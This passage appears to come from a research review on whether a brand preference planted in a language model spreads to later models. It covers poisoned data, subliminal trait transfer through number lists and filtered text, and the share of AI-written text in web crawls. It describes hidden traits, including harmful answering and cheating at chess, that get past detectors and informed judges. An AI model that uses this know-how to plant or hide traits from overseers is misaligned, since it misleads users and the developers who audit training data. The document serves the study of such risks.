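Continual training made less difference to the biographies than it did under DPO. With human openings, the final gap was 19.4 points under continual training and 17.9 under reinitialised training. With human examples, the continual model ended up with the smaller gap because its abilities had collapsed. The two methods differed clearly in a separate test of gender stereotypes with human openings, where the bias score rose from 0.51 to 1.02 under continual training and to 0.66 under reinitialised training.

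Deterministic decoding might explain why GPT-2 drifted so far, since it sharpens output the most. But none of the studies changed only the decoding and then followed an opinion or bias through a whole chain of models. Model size doesn't explain the results well. An existing bias grew most clearly in the two smallest models, but Roe and colleagues saw hopelessness and flattery grow in both their 4-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models.

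Measurement errors probably account for some of the growth. GPT-4o-mini gave high scores to strings of emojis, and the political classifier gave confident labels to text that barely made sense. Counting recommendations for Orlick and Tavant would be more reliable, because a reader could check the count, and answers that recommended neither camera would be easy to set aside.

None of the studies reproduces pretraining on the web. The biographies contain about 2 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of even a small pretraining corpus of 200 billion. Each chain followed a single line of models, with no publishers, crawlers or filters in between, and most had little or no text from neutral models or new human writers to dilute the leaning. The traits that Roe and colleagues planted rarely grew through copied text even under these conditions, which favour growth, so growth through the open web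 looks less likely. This evidence is weaker for a preference already in the weights of a widely used base model.

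## Experiments that pass a preference from one model to another through generated data

A model with a planted preference can pass it on through text that openly recommends Orlick, or through faint statistical traces in text about something else. Researchers have tested both routes over a single step, in which one new model is trained on another model's output. Open recommendations rarely appear in answers to general prompts, while the hidden traces can appear in answers to any prompt. The traces are much stronger when the two models are closely related, and mixing in data from other sources usually weakens them.

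### Prompts that miss the subject

Liang and colleagues studied a setup with two developers. The first trains a model on poisoned data. The second has that model answer a collection of prompts and trains a new model on the answers. The researchers found planted content in less than 0.1% of the text that the poisoned models generated, even though these models behaved as the attacker intended when a prompt touched on the planted subject.

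One planted opinion was uniform praise for Donald Trump, which a model has little chance to show unless a prompt mentions him. Among 3.2 million prompts in OpenO1, a dataset for teaching models to reason, the share that touched a planted subject ranged from roughly zero to 0.24%.

The same argument applies to cameras. Let q be the share of prompts about cameras, and p the probability that the model recommends Orlick in reply. The share of all answers that recommend Orlick is then

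q·p.

If q is 0.1% and p is 70%, 70 out of 100,000 answers recommend Orlick, compared with 50 from an unbiased model. Heavier poisoning could raise p to 100%, but even then only 100 answers would recommend Orlick.

Even a small share of planted text could be harmful. In the largest base model that Graf and colleagues trained, a brand preference still showed when planted text made up one token in 100,000. The camera answers above contain 40 more recommendations for Orlick than for Tavant, out of 100,000 answers in total. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Graf and colleagues planted one-sided text in pretraining, and later fine-tuning removed most of its effect. But the low count in generated text is better evidence that planted opinions are rare in a general dataset than that they have no effect on a narrow subject. On a camera review site, q is close to 1, so the argument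 from a low count doesn't apply.

Liang and colleagues also designed poisoning that does spread through answers to unrelated prompts, and it affected later models about as strongly as the first ones.

### Learning a preference from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that an opinion can pass between models through text in which it doesn't appear, contrary to the assumption behind the overlap argument. They told a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict numerical format, so the data contained no words. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists.

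The student picked up the preference. In experiments of this kind, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the version published in *Nature* in April 2026. Students of a teacher without a favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time. This control matters because fine-tuning on lists of numbers might by itself change which animals a model names.

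The researchers found no sign of the animal when they read many of the number lists themselves, and language models prompted to detect hidden traits could not do so reliably. A student trained on numbers from a harmful teacher also became more likely to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Computer code and worked solutions to mathematics problems could also pass on traits.

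Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, later passed on animal preferences through seven more kinds of task. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed on a tendency to cheat at chess and a habit of answering in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They also taught a student part of a new skill through unrelated text, but the student never matched its teacher, and the amount of transfer depended heavily on the set-up.

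The effect is sometimes tiny. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed from teacher to student in 7 of 8 models, but the shifts ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which a trait disappeared when the student's system prompt (its standing instructions) differed between training and testing. A favourite animal is also unusually easy to change, because a model has little reason to prefer owls to dolphins, whereas its view of a well-known camera is based on many reviews.

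### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student towards the teacher.

Notation from Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, makes the reason easier to see. Let Δ_T be the change to the original model that gives the teacher its preference. To a first approximation, when the student trains on the teacher's numbers, its first step points in the direction

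F·Δ_T.

Here F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly small changes to the model affect its predictions of the next number. A Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so

Δ_Tᵀ·F·Δ_T ≥ 0,

which means that the step never points away from the teacher. The product is zero only if the change that creates the preference has no effect on the numbers. In practice, a change that makes a network favour owls nearly always disturbs its other output a little, because the network uses the same weights for everything.

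The argument fails when the student starts from different weights. Δ_T is a list of adjustments to particular weights, and the weight in the same position in another network has a different function, so an adjustment that makes one model prefer owls would be close to meaningless in the other.

In the first experiments, numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to models with "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

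If this limit held strictly, hidden transfer would matter to a company that keeps fine-tuning one model on its own output and to developers who build on the same open base model, but not to a company that trains a model from random weights on a web crawl.

### Why hidden transfer takes so much text

Experiments on subliminal learning have usually needed tens of thousands of examples, even when teacher and student share a starting point. Chen and colleagues asked whether a smaller dataset lacks the necessary information or just contains too much noise. They added a known vector, Δ_T, to the teacher's internal activations and measured how closely a student could reconstruct it from number lists the teacher wrote. Some students saw only the tokens in those lists, while others also saw the teacher's probability for every possible next token.

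A few hundred lists with full probabilities were enough to recover the vector almost exactly. Students that saw only the written tokens did much worse, even with tens of thousands of lists, because text contains only one random draw from the teacher's probabilities at each position. If a love of owls makes the digit 7 slightly more likely after a 4, it takes many draws to detect the difference.

More training on the same text doesn't solve the problem. In this approximation, the part of Δ_T that a student has recovered after t steps is

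1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ,

where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly that part affects the numbers. If ηλ is 0.1, the student recovers almost all of it within 100 steps. If ηλ is 0.001, it recovers about 10% after 100 steps and 95% after 3,000. By then it has also learned the random noise of its particular dataset, and the noise grows most in the parts of Δ_T that affect the numbers least. New samples from the teacher reduce the noise, but repeated passes over old ones don't.

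Published web text contains tokens but not their probabilities, so a model that trains on it has the harder version of the task. If a hundred websites copied one buying guide, the copies would add to the open praise of Orlick but very little to the hidden signal. A hundred newly generated guides would strengthen both, even if they came from the same few prompts, because Chen and colleagues found that fresh answers to old prompts worked as well as new prompts.

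### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point greatly helps a preference pass from one model to another but isn't necessary. They used two families of small open models, Pythia (mostly with 160 million parameters) and OLMo (with 1 billion). Both families include near-identical models that differ in their random starting weights or in their pretraining data. The researchers fine-tuned teacher models to favour an animal, had them write numbers, and trained student models on those numbers. They compared each student with controls trained on an unaltered model's numbers.

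The table gives the percentage of students that favoured the animal more than every control did. The last column shows how much the probability of naming the animal rose in those students alone.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
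| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The cross-model effects are real. In the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance alone would produce more than 586 such students only 5% of the time. But the medians overstate these effects because they exclude every student that failed to beat the controls. Between Pythia models with different starting weights, more than 80% of students were excluded, so a typical attempt produced no clear transfer.

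A few attempts worked very well. The largest rise between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. In many of the strongest results, the students had trained for so long that they also became worse at predicting ordinary text, which a developer would probably notice. The OLMo students showed little of this damage.

The second row shows that the advantage of a shared starting point can disappear quickly. Those teachers and students began with identical weights and saw the same text in a different order, but the median rise fell from 35 points to 6. In OLMo, models that shared starting weights but not a corpus did no better than models that shared neither. Models from two separate pretraining runs at the same company might therefore pass very little to each other through hidden traces.

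Part of the signal lies in number frequencies alone. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, the artificial lists kept 40–92% of the original transfer between copies of the same model. In OLMo, they kept only 5–36%, so most of OLMo's signal must depend on the order of the numbers or on their relation to the prompt.

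When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written numbers, it mattered much less whether the two models were related. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. This result is relevant to distillation by companies that have access to those probabilities, which web pages don't include.

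### Political and religious sentiment

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used ordinary requests, such as explaining a technical term or listing things to pack for a trip. These leave a teacher model more room for expression than lists of numbers do. They told Google's Gemma 3 to answer briefly and with a positive sentiment towards one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or that another model judged to favour it. Most of the remaining answers looked plain and short.

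The researchers trained four student models from three developers on this data, then asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, country or religion. Students trained on answers from an unprompted teacher almost never named the subject. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named it after training on the slanted answers. For the second column, a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked removed further suspicious answers before training. For the third, another model reworded every answer.

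| Subject | Random tenth of answers removed | Informed judge | All answers reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Gemma and GPT-4.1 come from different companies, so the experiment goes well beyond the limit that Cloud and colleagues found. The size of the effect varied widely between students. After training on data that favoured Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him 96% of the time and a Gemma 4 model 6%. For Catholicism, the Gemma model showed the larger effect, with 38% against 12% for Qwen3-14B.

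Nobody knows exactly what carries the sentiment. Readers of an early version pointed out that some slanted answers were fairly obvious. Draganov and colleagues acknowledge in a follow-up post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, that the pro-Stalin answers repeatedly mentioned "forging ahead" and crushing dissent. The informed judge later removed several pro-British answers, including a list of party supplies that contained "bin liners". But the judge removed fewer than 6% of answers for any subject, and most of the effect usually remained.

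Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from their pretraining text, so all of them associate certain words and ways of framing an answer with Britain or Catholicism. This would explain why the sentiment survived rewording and passed between models from different companies. It fits poorly with the finding that when the researchers created the slant by altering a teacher's activations, students usually learned less of it, even though the teacher's answers expressed it openly.

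If shared associations explain the transfer, a preference for a camera brand should be harder to pass on this way. Britain has a recognisable vocabulary and Catholicism has two thousand years of literature, but Orlick owners and Tavant owners use much the same language. The researchers did not test any commercial brands. They tested 30 public figures and found an effect for many of them, but could not predict how strong it would be. Figures that a student model already favoured tended to gain more, especially in the smaller models.

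The experiment is also an unusually strong test because the teacher, Gemma, had instructions to write warmly about its subject in every answer, including answers about something else. A model that only recommends Orlick when someone asks about cameras has no such instructions, and its answers about train timetables may contain hardly any trace of the preference.

A preference can also pass between different models when one selects existing answers for another to train on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments where a model with a hidden instruction selected pairs of answers for preference training. Unrelated student models that trained on these pairs picked up the selecting model's trait. This makes it more plausible that a model used as a judge could spread its own taste in brands, as Parikh suspected of GPT-4o. However, the researchers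 designed the selection specifically to have that effect.

### Related preferences

Hidden transfer is often imprecise. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured what happened to all 30 in the student. For a teacher with favourite z, they defined the gain of an answer z′ as the average over several questions of

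log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ],

where the two probabilities are the student's chances of giving that answer after and before training. A teacher that loved emerald, for instance, raised the student's preference for green by more than its preference for emerald.

Across 900 combinations of teacher and set-up, the teacher's favourite gained more than all 29 rival answers in 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance. At least one rival gained more than the favourite in the other 75%, and in 56% of all cases such a rival came from the same group as the favourite, such as a similar hue or a city in the same region. The student learned something about the particular favourite and a good deal about similar answers. Teachers and students always started from the same weights, so the result may not hold between different models.

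A hidden preference for Orlick could therefore reach a student model as a preference for similar cameras. Because Orlick and Tavant are alike, the student might recommend both more often, and phones or more expensive brands less often, while the balance between the two hardly changed. A researcher who compared only Orlick and Tavant would then find no transfer, even though the student's advice had changed.

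### How much of the data has to be affected

Draganov and colleagues mostly used datasets made up entirely of slanted answers. In a smaller set of experiments, they mixed slanted answers with clean ones. A dataset with 2,000 slanted answers out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. They concluded that the effect depends on the percentage of slanted answers rather than the absolute number.

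Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, whose trigger phrases never occur in clean data. A reader of the follow-up post pointed out that a general fondness for Catholicism has no trigger, so every clean answer counteracts it.

The approximation from Chen and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that a fraction f of the data comes from the teacher and the rest from the student's own original model, in reply to similar prompts. If Δ_S is how far the student has changed so far, the average pull on it is

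F·(f·Δ_T − Δ_S).

The pull on the student disappears once its change, Δ_S, equals f·Δ_T, where Δ_T is the teacher's change and f is the fraction of the data that comes from the teacher. This holds however large the dataset is. If 75% of the data came from the teacher, the student would end up with three quarters of the teacher's change.

Real experiments suggest an even steeper decline. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer nearly disappeared when an unbiased teacher supplied a quarter of the data, as summarized in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The follow-up post on *Phantom Transfer* reports that a dataset had no effect when half of it was clean and the other half was slanted answers to open-ended requests, the kind that usually carried the most sentiment. If so, the two mixtures with 40% slanted answers may not have had much effect either, and their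 agreement is weak evidence for an exact percentage rule. Their agreement still counts against the idea that a fixed number of examples is enough.

The experiments by Clarke and colleagues are an exception, because adding clean data made hidden transfer stronger. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, so the teacher's lists made up less than 5% of the data. A new student trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

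With only the affected lists, the student can't tell whether German goes with Michael or with number lists in general. The clean lists settle the question. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that a student shows when it sees the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + r·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of affected and clean examples, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the affected ones. The constants a and c set how much evidence it takes for the model to connect the trait with the task or with the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 affected lists alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated text leaves it at 3%. With only 100 affected lists, L stays near 6% even after the clean lists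 are added, so some minimum number of affected lists is necessary. In the experiment, the student began to learn the habit with about 500 affected lists.

When Clarke and colleagues removed all names from the data in nine versions of the experiment, German answers fell to zero in every one, including versions where they had exceeded 90%. This is the most relevant result for planted preferences, which by definition have no trigger such as a name. It supports the view that dilution weakens an ordinary preference.

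However, websites may supply cues by accident. If every guide on the travel site follows the same template, a later model could learn to favour Orlick only when it writes in that format. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar concern that when developers combine the output of several specialised models, a subject such as law or medicine could act as the cue. A general test of the new model might then miss the preference.

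Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, report a much lower threshold. About 250 lists of numbers were enough to pass on a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes between copies of GPT-2. But they mixed in no clean data, so their experiment doesn't test dilution. They also used an automatic measure of text similarity to judge whether an answer agreed with the user, which is a crude method for a very small model's output.

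### Small doses in a web crawl

Other text in a web crawl dilutes open recommendations and hidden traces by different amounts. Suppose a model with a preference for Orlick wrote 1% of all the text in the crawl but 25% of the text about cameras. Only the other 75% of camera text dilutes its recommendations, so the product s·m in the recurrence is 0.25. Its hidden traces are spread over everything it wrote, so the other 99% of the crawl dilutes them.

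A rough calculation suggests that little of the hidden signal would remain. When all the training data came from a different model, Tang and colleagues found a median rise of about 1 to 3 points among the students that showed an effect. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the share of affected text, 1% of the crawl would contribute 0.03 points at most. With a gain of 1 and a model that favours Orlick by 20 points, the open recommendations would contribute 5 points. Removing every mention of Orlick from the corpus would stop the open recommendations but leave the hidden traces, which would hardly matter on these numbers.

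The calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. All these experiments fine-tuned models that were already pretrained, and Clarke and colleagues say they have not tested pretraining. One percent of a trillion-token corpus is 10 billion tokens, far more text than any of these students saw, so random noise would be much less of an obstacle. The percentage rule implies that the extra volume wouldn't help, but researchers have checked that rule only on datasets of a few thousand answers. The share could also be much higher than 1% if many models had picked up the same preference.

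Developers normally fine-tune a model after training it on a web crawl, which could weaken either kind of influence. But in most of the experiments on hidden transfer, training on the teacher's text was the last step before the test.

Post-training is a more likely place for hidden transfer, because developers often get much of their fine-tuning data from very few models. The "Think" version of OLMo 3 was trained on examples from only two teacher models. If one of them had a strong preference, the affected share of the data could be close to the levels at which Draganov and colleagues observed transfer between unrelated models. The developer would also choose the prompts, and could leave out any about cameras without removing the traces of the preference.

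## How much AI-written text web crawls contain

In the two main measurements of 2026, 10% and 24% of crawled web pages contained AI-written text. Both used samples from Common Crawl. The recurrence depends on the synthetic share of the text on a single subject, which neither measured, but the measurements give some idea of how large that share could be.

### The two main measurements

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI-generated) with Open Pangram, a free detection model, and flagged those that scored at least 0.2. They flagged 10% of the July 2026 pages.

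The figure was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew Research Center found on 10–15% of the pages in each crawl. News articles and blog posts probably carry dates more often than product pages.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls. It estimates that a model had written or edited text on 23.6% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

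### Why the figures differ

Language doesn't explain the gap between Pew's 10% and the higher estimate from Visokay and colleagues. They estimate an AI share of 32.8% for pages in English only, 20.2% for pages that combine English with another language, and 17.0% for pages without English. Pew's 10% should therefore be compared with a figure between 28% and 33%, depending on whether bilingual pages count as English. Both studies include AI-edited text, so that doesn't explain the gap either.

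The choice of pages explains more of the difference. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other repeated elements, then kept only pages with at least 500 characters of remaining text, about 58% of pages. Bestvater and colleagues used the whole body text and set no minimum length. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without these steps, the same detector would flag 13–19% of English pages. They present this range as consistent with Pew's result, although Pew's figure of 10% is below it.

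Pew's settings may also have been stricter. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, but 4.5% of the English-only pages that Visokay and colleagues took from crawls before 2022. Almost all of these flags must be false positives, since few people were publishing model output then. A stricter setting produces fewer false positives but misses more AI-written text.

Finally, Pew reports the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the correction is

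true share = (f − u)/(v − u),

where f is the flagged share, u is the share of human pages that the detector wrongly flags, and v is the share of AI-written pages that it catches. With f = 10% and u = 1%, the true share would be 12.6% if the detector caught 72.5% of AI-written pages, and 18.4% if it caught half. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model, which allows the error rates to differ by language and, for false positives, by type of site and length of text.

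### How reliable the detectors are

Crawls from before AI-written text was common can be used to measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, but nobody has a list of the AI-written pages in a current crawl. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated v, the share of AI-written text that the detector catches, from collections of texts whose origin was known, many of them written by models from 2023. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI-written texts in languages other than English, so their estimate of how many non-English pages are AI-written is uncertain. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% under different reasonable assumptions.

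Their margin of error for the overall share, 22.9–24.4%, is too narrow because it assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed once after 2021 and then stayed the same. When the researchers let the false-positive rate change gradually in a small pilot, the estimate for the latest crawls fell to between 9% and 22%, and they could not tell from the data which assumption was better. They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on the English pages, but in their analysis it did little better than chance, so the result depends mainly on Open Pangram. The evidence for a large increase since 2022 is much stronger than the evidence for any exact level.

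Text from the newest models can escape detection. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites that consist mostly of machine-written text. It scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and classified the site by the spread of the scores. In tests, this method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. One of the false positives was a site that hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to mistake text that models have memorised for model output.

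In September 2026, He and Govindan created 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, and their method detected none of them. It also missed sites they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so their figures for the web are lower bounds. Pangram's commercial detector caught all the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

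### New pages

The AI-written share is higher among new pages than in a crawl as a whole, because a crawl also contains many pages from before language models were in wide use. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) found that about half of new English articles were mostly AI-written. Graphite, a marketing agency, checked 55,400 articles and list-style posts from Common Crawl with three commercial detectors and averaged the results. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, less than 2% of test articles written by three recent models.

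Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, grouped English pages by the month the Internet Archive first saved them and tested the oldest saved copy of each for AI-written text. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly archived pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
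| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages of any age, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
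| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in early 2026, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | At least 21% |

The AI-written share that Graphite measured has stayed near 50% since early 2025, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) took as a sign that AI had not taken over online writing. That steady share is hard to reconcile with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found, because if a constant half of all new pages were AI-written, the share in the whole crawl would approach 50% more and more slowly. One explanation may be that product pages and business sites, which Graphite left out, were still switching to AI. Alternatively, the detectors' accuracy may have changed in a way that exaggerated the recent growth.

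Some older sites have also been switching to AI-written text. He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites. On 14% of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a change.

### Where the AI-written text is

AI-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six groups by PageRank, a score based on how many links lead to a site and how important the linking sites are. In August 2026, AI-written text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the highest, which includes Yahoo and the Internet Archive. The two lowest groups held about 70% of all pages and accounted for 79% of the increase in AI-written text since December 2021.

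The share was 29.5% on .com sites, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Differences in language, page length and links explain only a small part of these gaps. Pew's figures are lower but follow the same order, from about 9% on .com to about 1% on .edu and .gov.

Because of these differences, the AI-written share of English text about cameras is probably higher than the average for the whole web. People discuss cameras on shop sites, review sites and small blogs, which are mostly on .com and often have few links from other sites, and rarely on government sites. He and Govindan also found that mostly machine-written sites are more likely than other sites to sell goods or services.

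Long pages are also more likely to contain AI-written text than short ones (30% against 15%), assuming the detectors work equally well at any length. If the difference is real, AI-written text makes up more of a crawl's words than the page counts suggest, which matters because language models learn from tokens rather than whole pages. Buying guides tend to be long, so they may be among the pages more likely to contain AI-written text.

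The share of AI-written text can vary between sections of the same newspaper. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that detectors flagged 4.5% of opinion articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, 6.4 times the rate for news articles from the same papers. An average over all articles in the three papers would therefore understate AI use in the articles that argue for a view.

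Search engines may bring AI-written text to more readers. When He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing in 2025, 63.5% of the searches returned at least one mostly machine-written site among the first 20 results. These sites ranked almost as high as the others. But Graphite reports that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT, so the Bing result may not apply elsewhere.

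### Em dashes and favoured words

Language models have already changed the style of writing on the web. Bestvater and colleagues counted uses of several stylistic features typical of AI-written text on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The table gives the counts per 10,000 words.

| Habit | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
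| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Favoured words, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The increase in em dashes is the most convincing evidence of AI-written text. Most of the increase in favoured words came between the first two periods, and the starting values are probably unreliable because few pages in the early 2023 crawls could have been published after ChatGPT's release. From the second half of 2023 on, favoured words became only 21% more common, while em dashes became 2.7 times as common.

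Em dashes could have become more common on the web even if human writers hadn't changed their habits. If people still used 5 per 10,000 words and models wrote a third of the text, the models would need to use about 24 per 10,000 words to account for the rise. The counts are therefore good evidence that model habits reach the web, but they don't show that people or later models have adopted those habits.

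A preference for Orlick would spread less easily than em dashes. A model can use em dashes in any answer, but it can recommend a camera only when the subject comes up. Models from several developers share habits of style, whereas a planted preference may exist in only one model. Publishers also have little reason to remove an em dash, while a shop that sells Tavant cameras would want to change a guide that recommends Orlick.

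### Viewpoints and tone

Dolezal and colleagues also compared the content of monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025. Pages were more similar in meaning in months with more AI-written text (a correlation of 0.47). On average, AI-written pages were 33% more similar to each other than human-written pages were. The researchers interpret this as a narrowing of ideas and viewpoints.

However, the similarity measure can't distinguish shared viewpoints from shared topics. If people use AI mainly to write marketing pages, those pages will resemble each other even if they recommend different products. The similarity scores were also very low, at 0.070 for AI-written pages and 0.053 for human-written ones, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

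Months with more AI-written text also had more pages with a positive tone (a correlation of 0.56), and AI-written pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for human-written ones. Many things changed on the web over those years, so neither correlation proves that AI was the cause. Pages could also become equally more positive about Orlick and Tavant, which would leave the balance between them unchanged.

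The researchers found no significant increase in factual errors or uniformity of style, but they had so few monthly samples that they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their measure of style compares three-character sequences, so a few extra em dashes would barely change it.

### From the whole web to one subject

The AI-written share of text about cameras could be far above or below the web average. If 0.1% of all text is about cameras, models could write all of it and raise the overall share by at most 0.1 percentage points.

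A planted preference probably affects later models' opinions of new products much more than their opinions of old ones. A camera released in 2015 has years of human-written reviews, but one released in 2026 is covered only by new pages, where estimates of the AI-written share range from about a third to a half.

The measurements also leave out many places where people give opinions. Visokay and colleagues excluded short texts such as single reviews and comments, and Common Crawl misses much of the big social media platforms. But most of the studies count AI-edited pages as AI-written. A photographer who asks a model to tidy up a review may still recommend the same camera, so the share of opinions that originate with models could be lower than the share of AI-written text.

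The table applies some of the measured shares to the recurrence, assuming a gain of 1.4 and a planted shift of 5 points. It also assumes that every model that wrote the synthetic text favours Orlick (m = 1). This last assumption is extreme, and these studies don't measure which model wrote each page.

| Synthetic share | s·m·k | One-off plant, next generation | Lasting plant settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
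| 10% | 0.14 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| 24% | 0.34 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 33% | 0.46 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 3.5 | 16.7 |

With this gain, a one-off preference would grow only if models wrote more than 71% of the text about cameras. The averages are all lower, and corpus builders' filters will change the share. But the share for a newly released camera could pass 71% if a few sites published thousands of machine-written guides to it before many people had reviewed it.

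## Content farms, product pages and fake reviews

A language model can write a page without deciding what the page recommends. If a shop asks for a guide that recommends Tavant, the guide will praise Tavant even if the model has a planted preference for Orlick. The preference gets onto the web only when a site's operator leaves the choice to the model, for example by asking for the five best travel cameras. AI detectors can't tell these two kinds of page apart, so the share of text about cameras that is AI-generated is a poor measure of how much of it reflects a model's own preference.

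### The operator's opinion and the model's own

Let a be the share of machine-written text about cameras in which the model picked the winner. Operators picked it in the rest, and those pages lean towards Orlick by b points on average. With the other symbols as before, the shift in the next model is

x(next) = k·s·[a·m·x + (1 − a)·b]

The x term passes on the planted preference, while the b term adds the same amount in every generation regardless of what earlier models preferred, much like planted pages that stay online.

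Suppose that models wrote half of the text about cameras, that all of them favour Orlick, and that the gain is 1.4. If the models picked every winner, 70% of the shift would carry over to the next generation, compared with 28% if operators picked the winner on 60% of the pages. If those operators leaned towards Orlick by 10 points, they would add 4.2 points in each generation, and the shift would settle near 5.8 points even if nobody had planted an opinion in a model. If they leaned towards Tavant by the same amount, later models would end up shifted 5.8 points towards Tavant, and a one-off preference for Orlick would fade.

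Nobody appears to have measured a. The best clue to it is how each kind of publisher makes money.

### Buying guides and product listings

Many "best of" lists earn their publisher a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. If Orlick and Tavant pay the same commission, the publisher has little reason to care which one ranks first, and the cheapest way to fill the page is to let a model do the ranking. These lists are therefore probably the main way a planted brand preference gets into published text. But if Orlick pays more, the publisher has a reason to tell the model to rank Orlick first.

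A list also weakens the preference. A page that ranks Orlick first and Tavant second praises both cameras, so a later model may learn little from it except that both are good. The lists will also differ from page to page, as ChatGPT's answers to shoppers' questions did. A planted preference would therefore make Orlick appear on more lists and nearer the top, but not always first.

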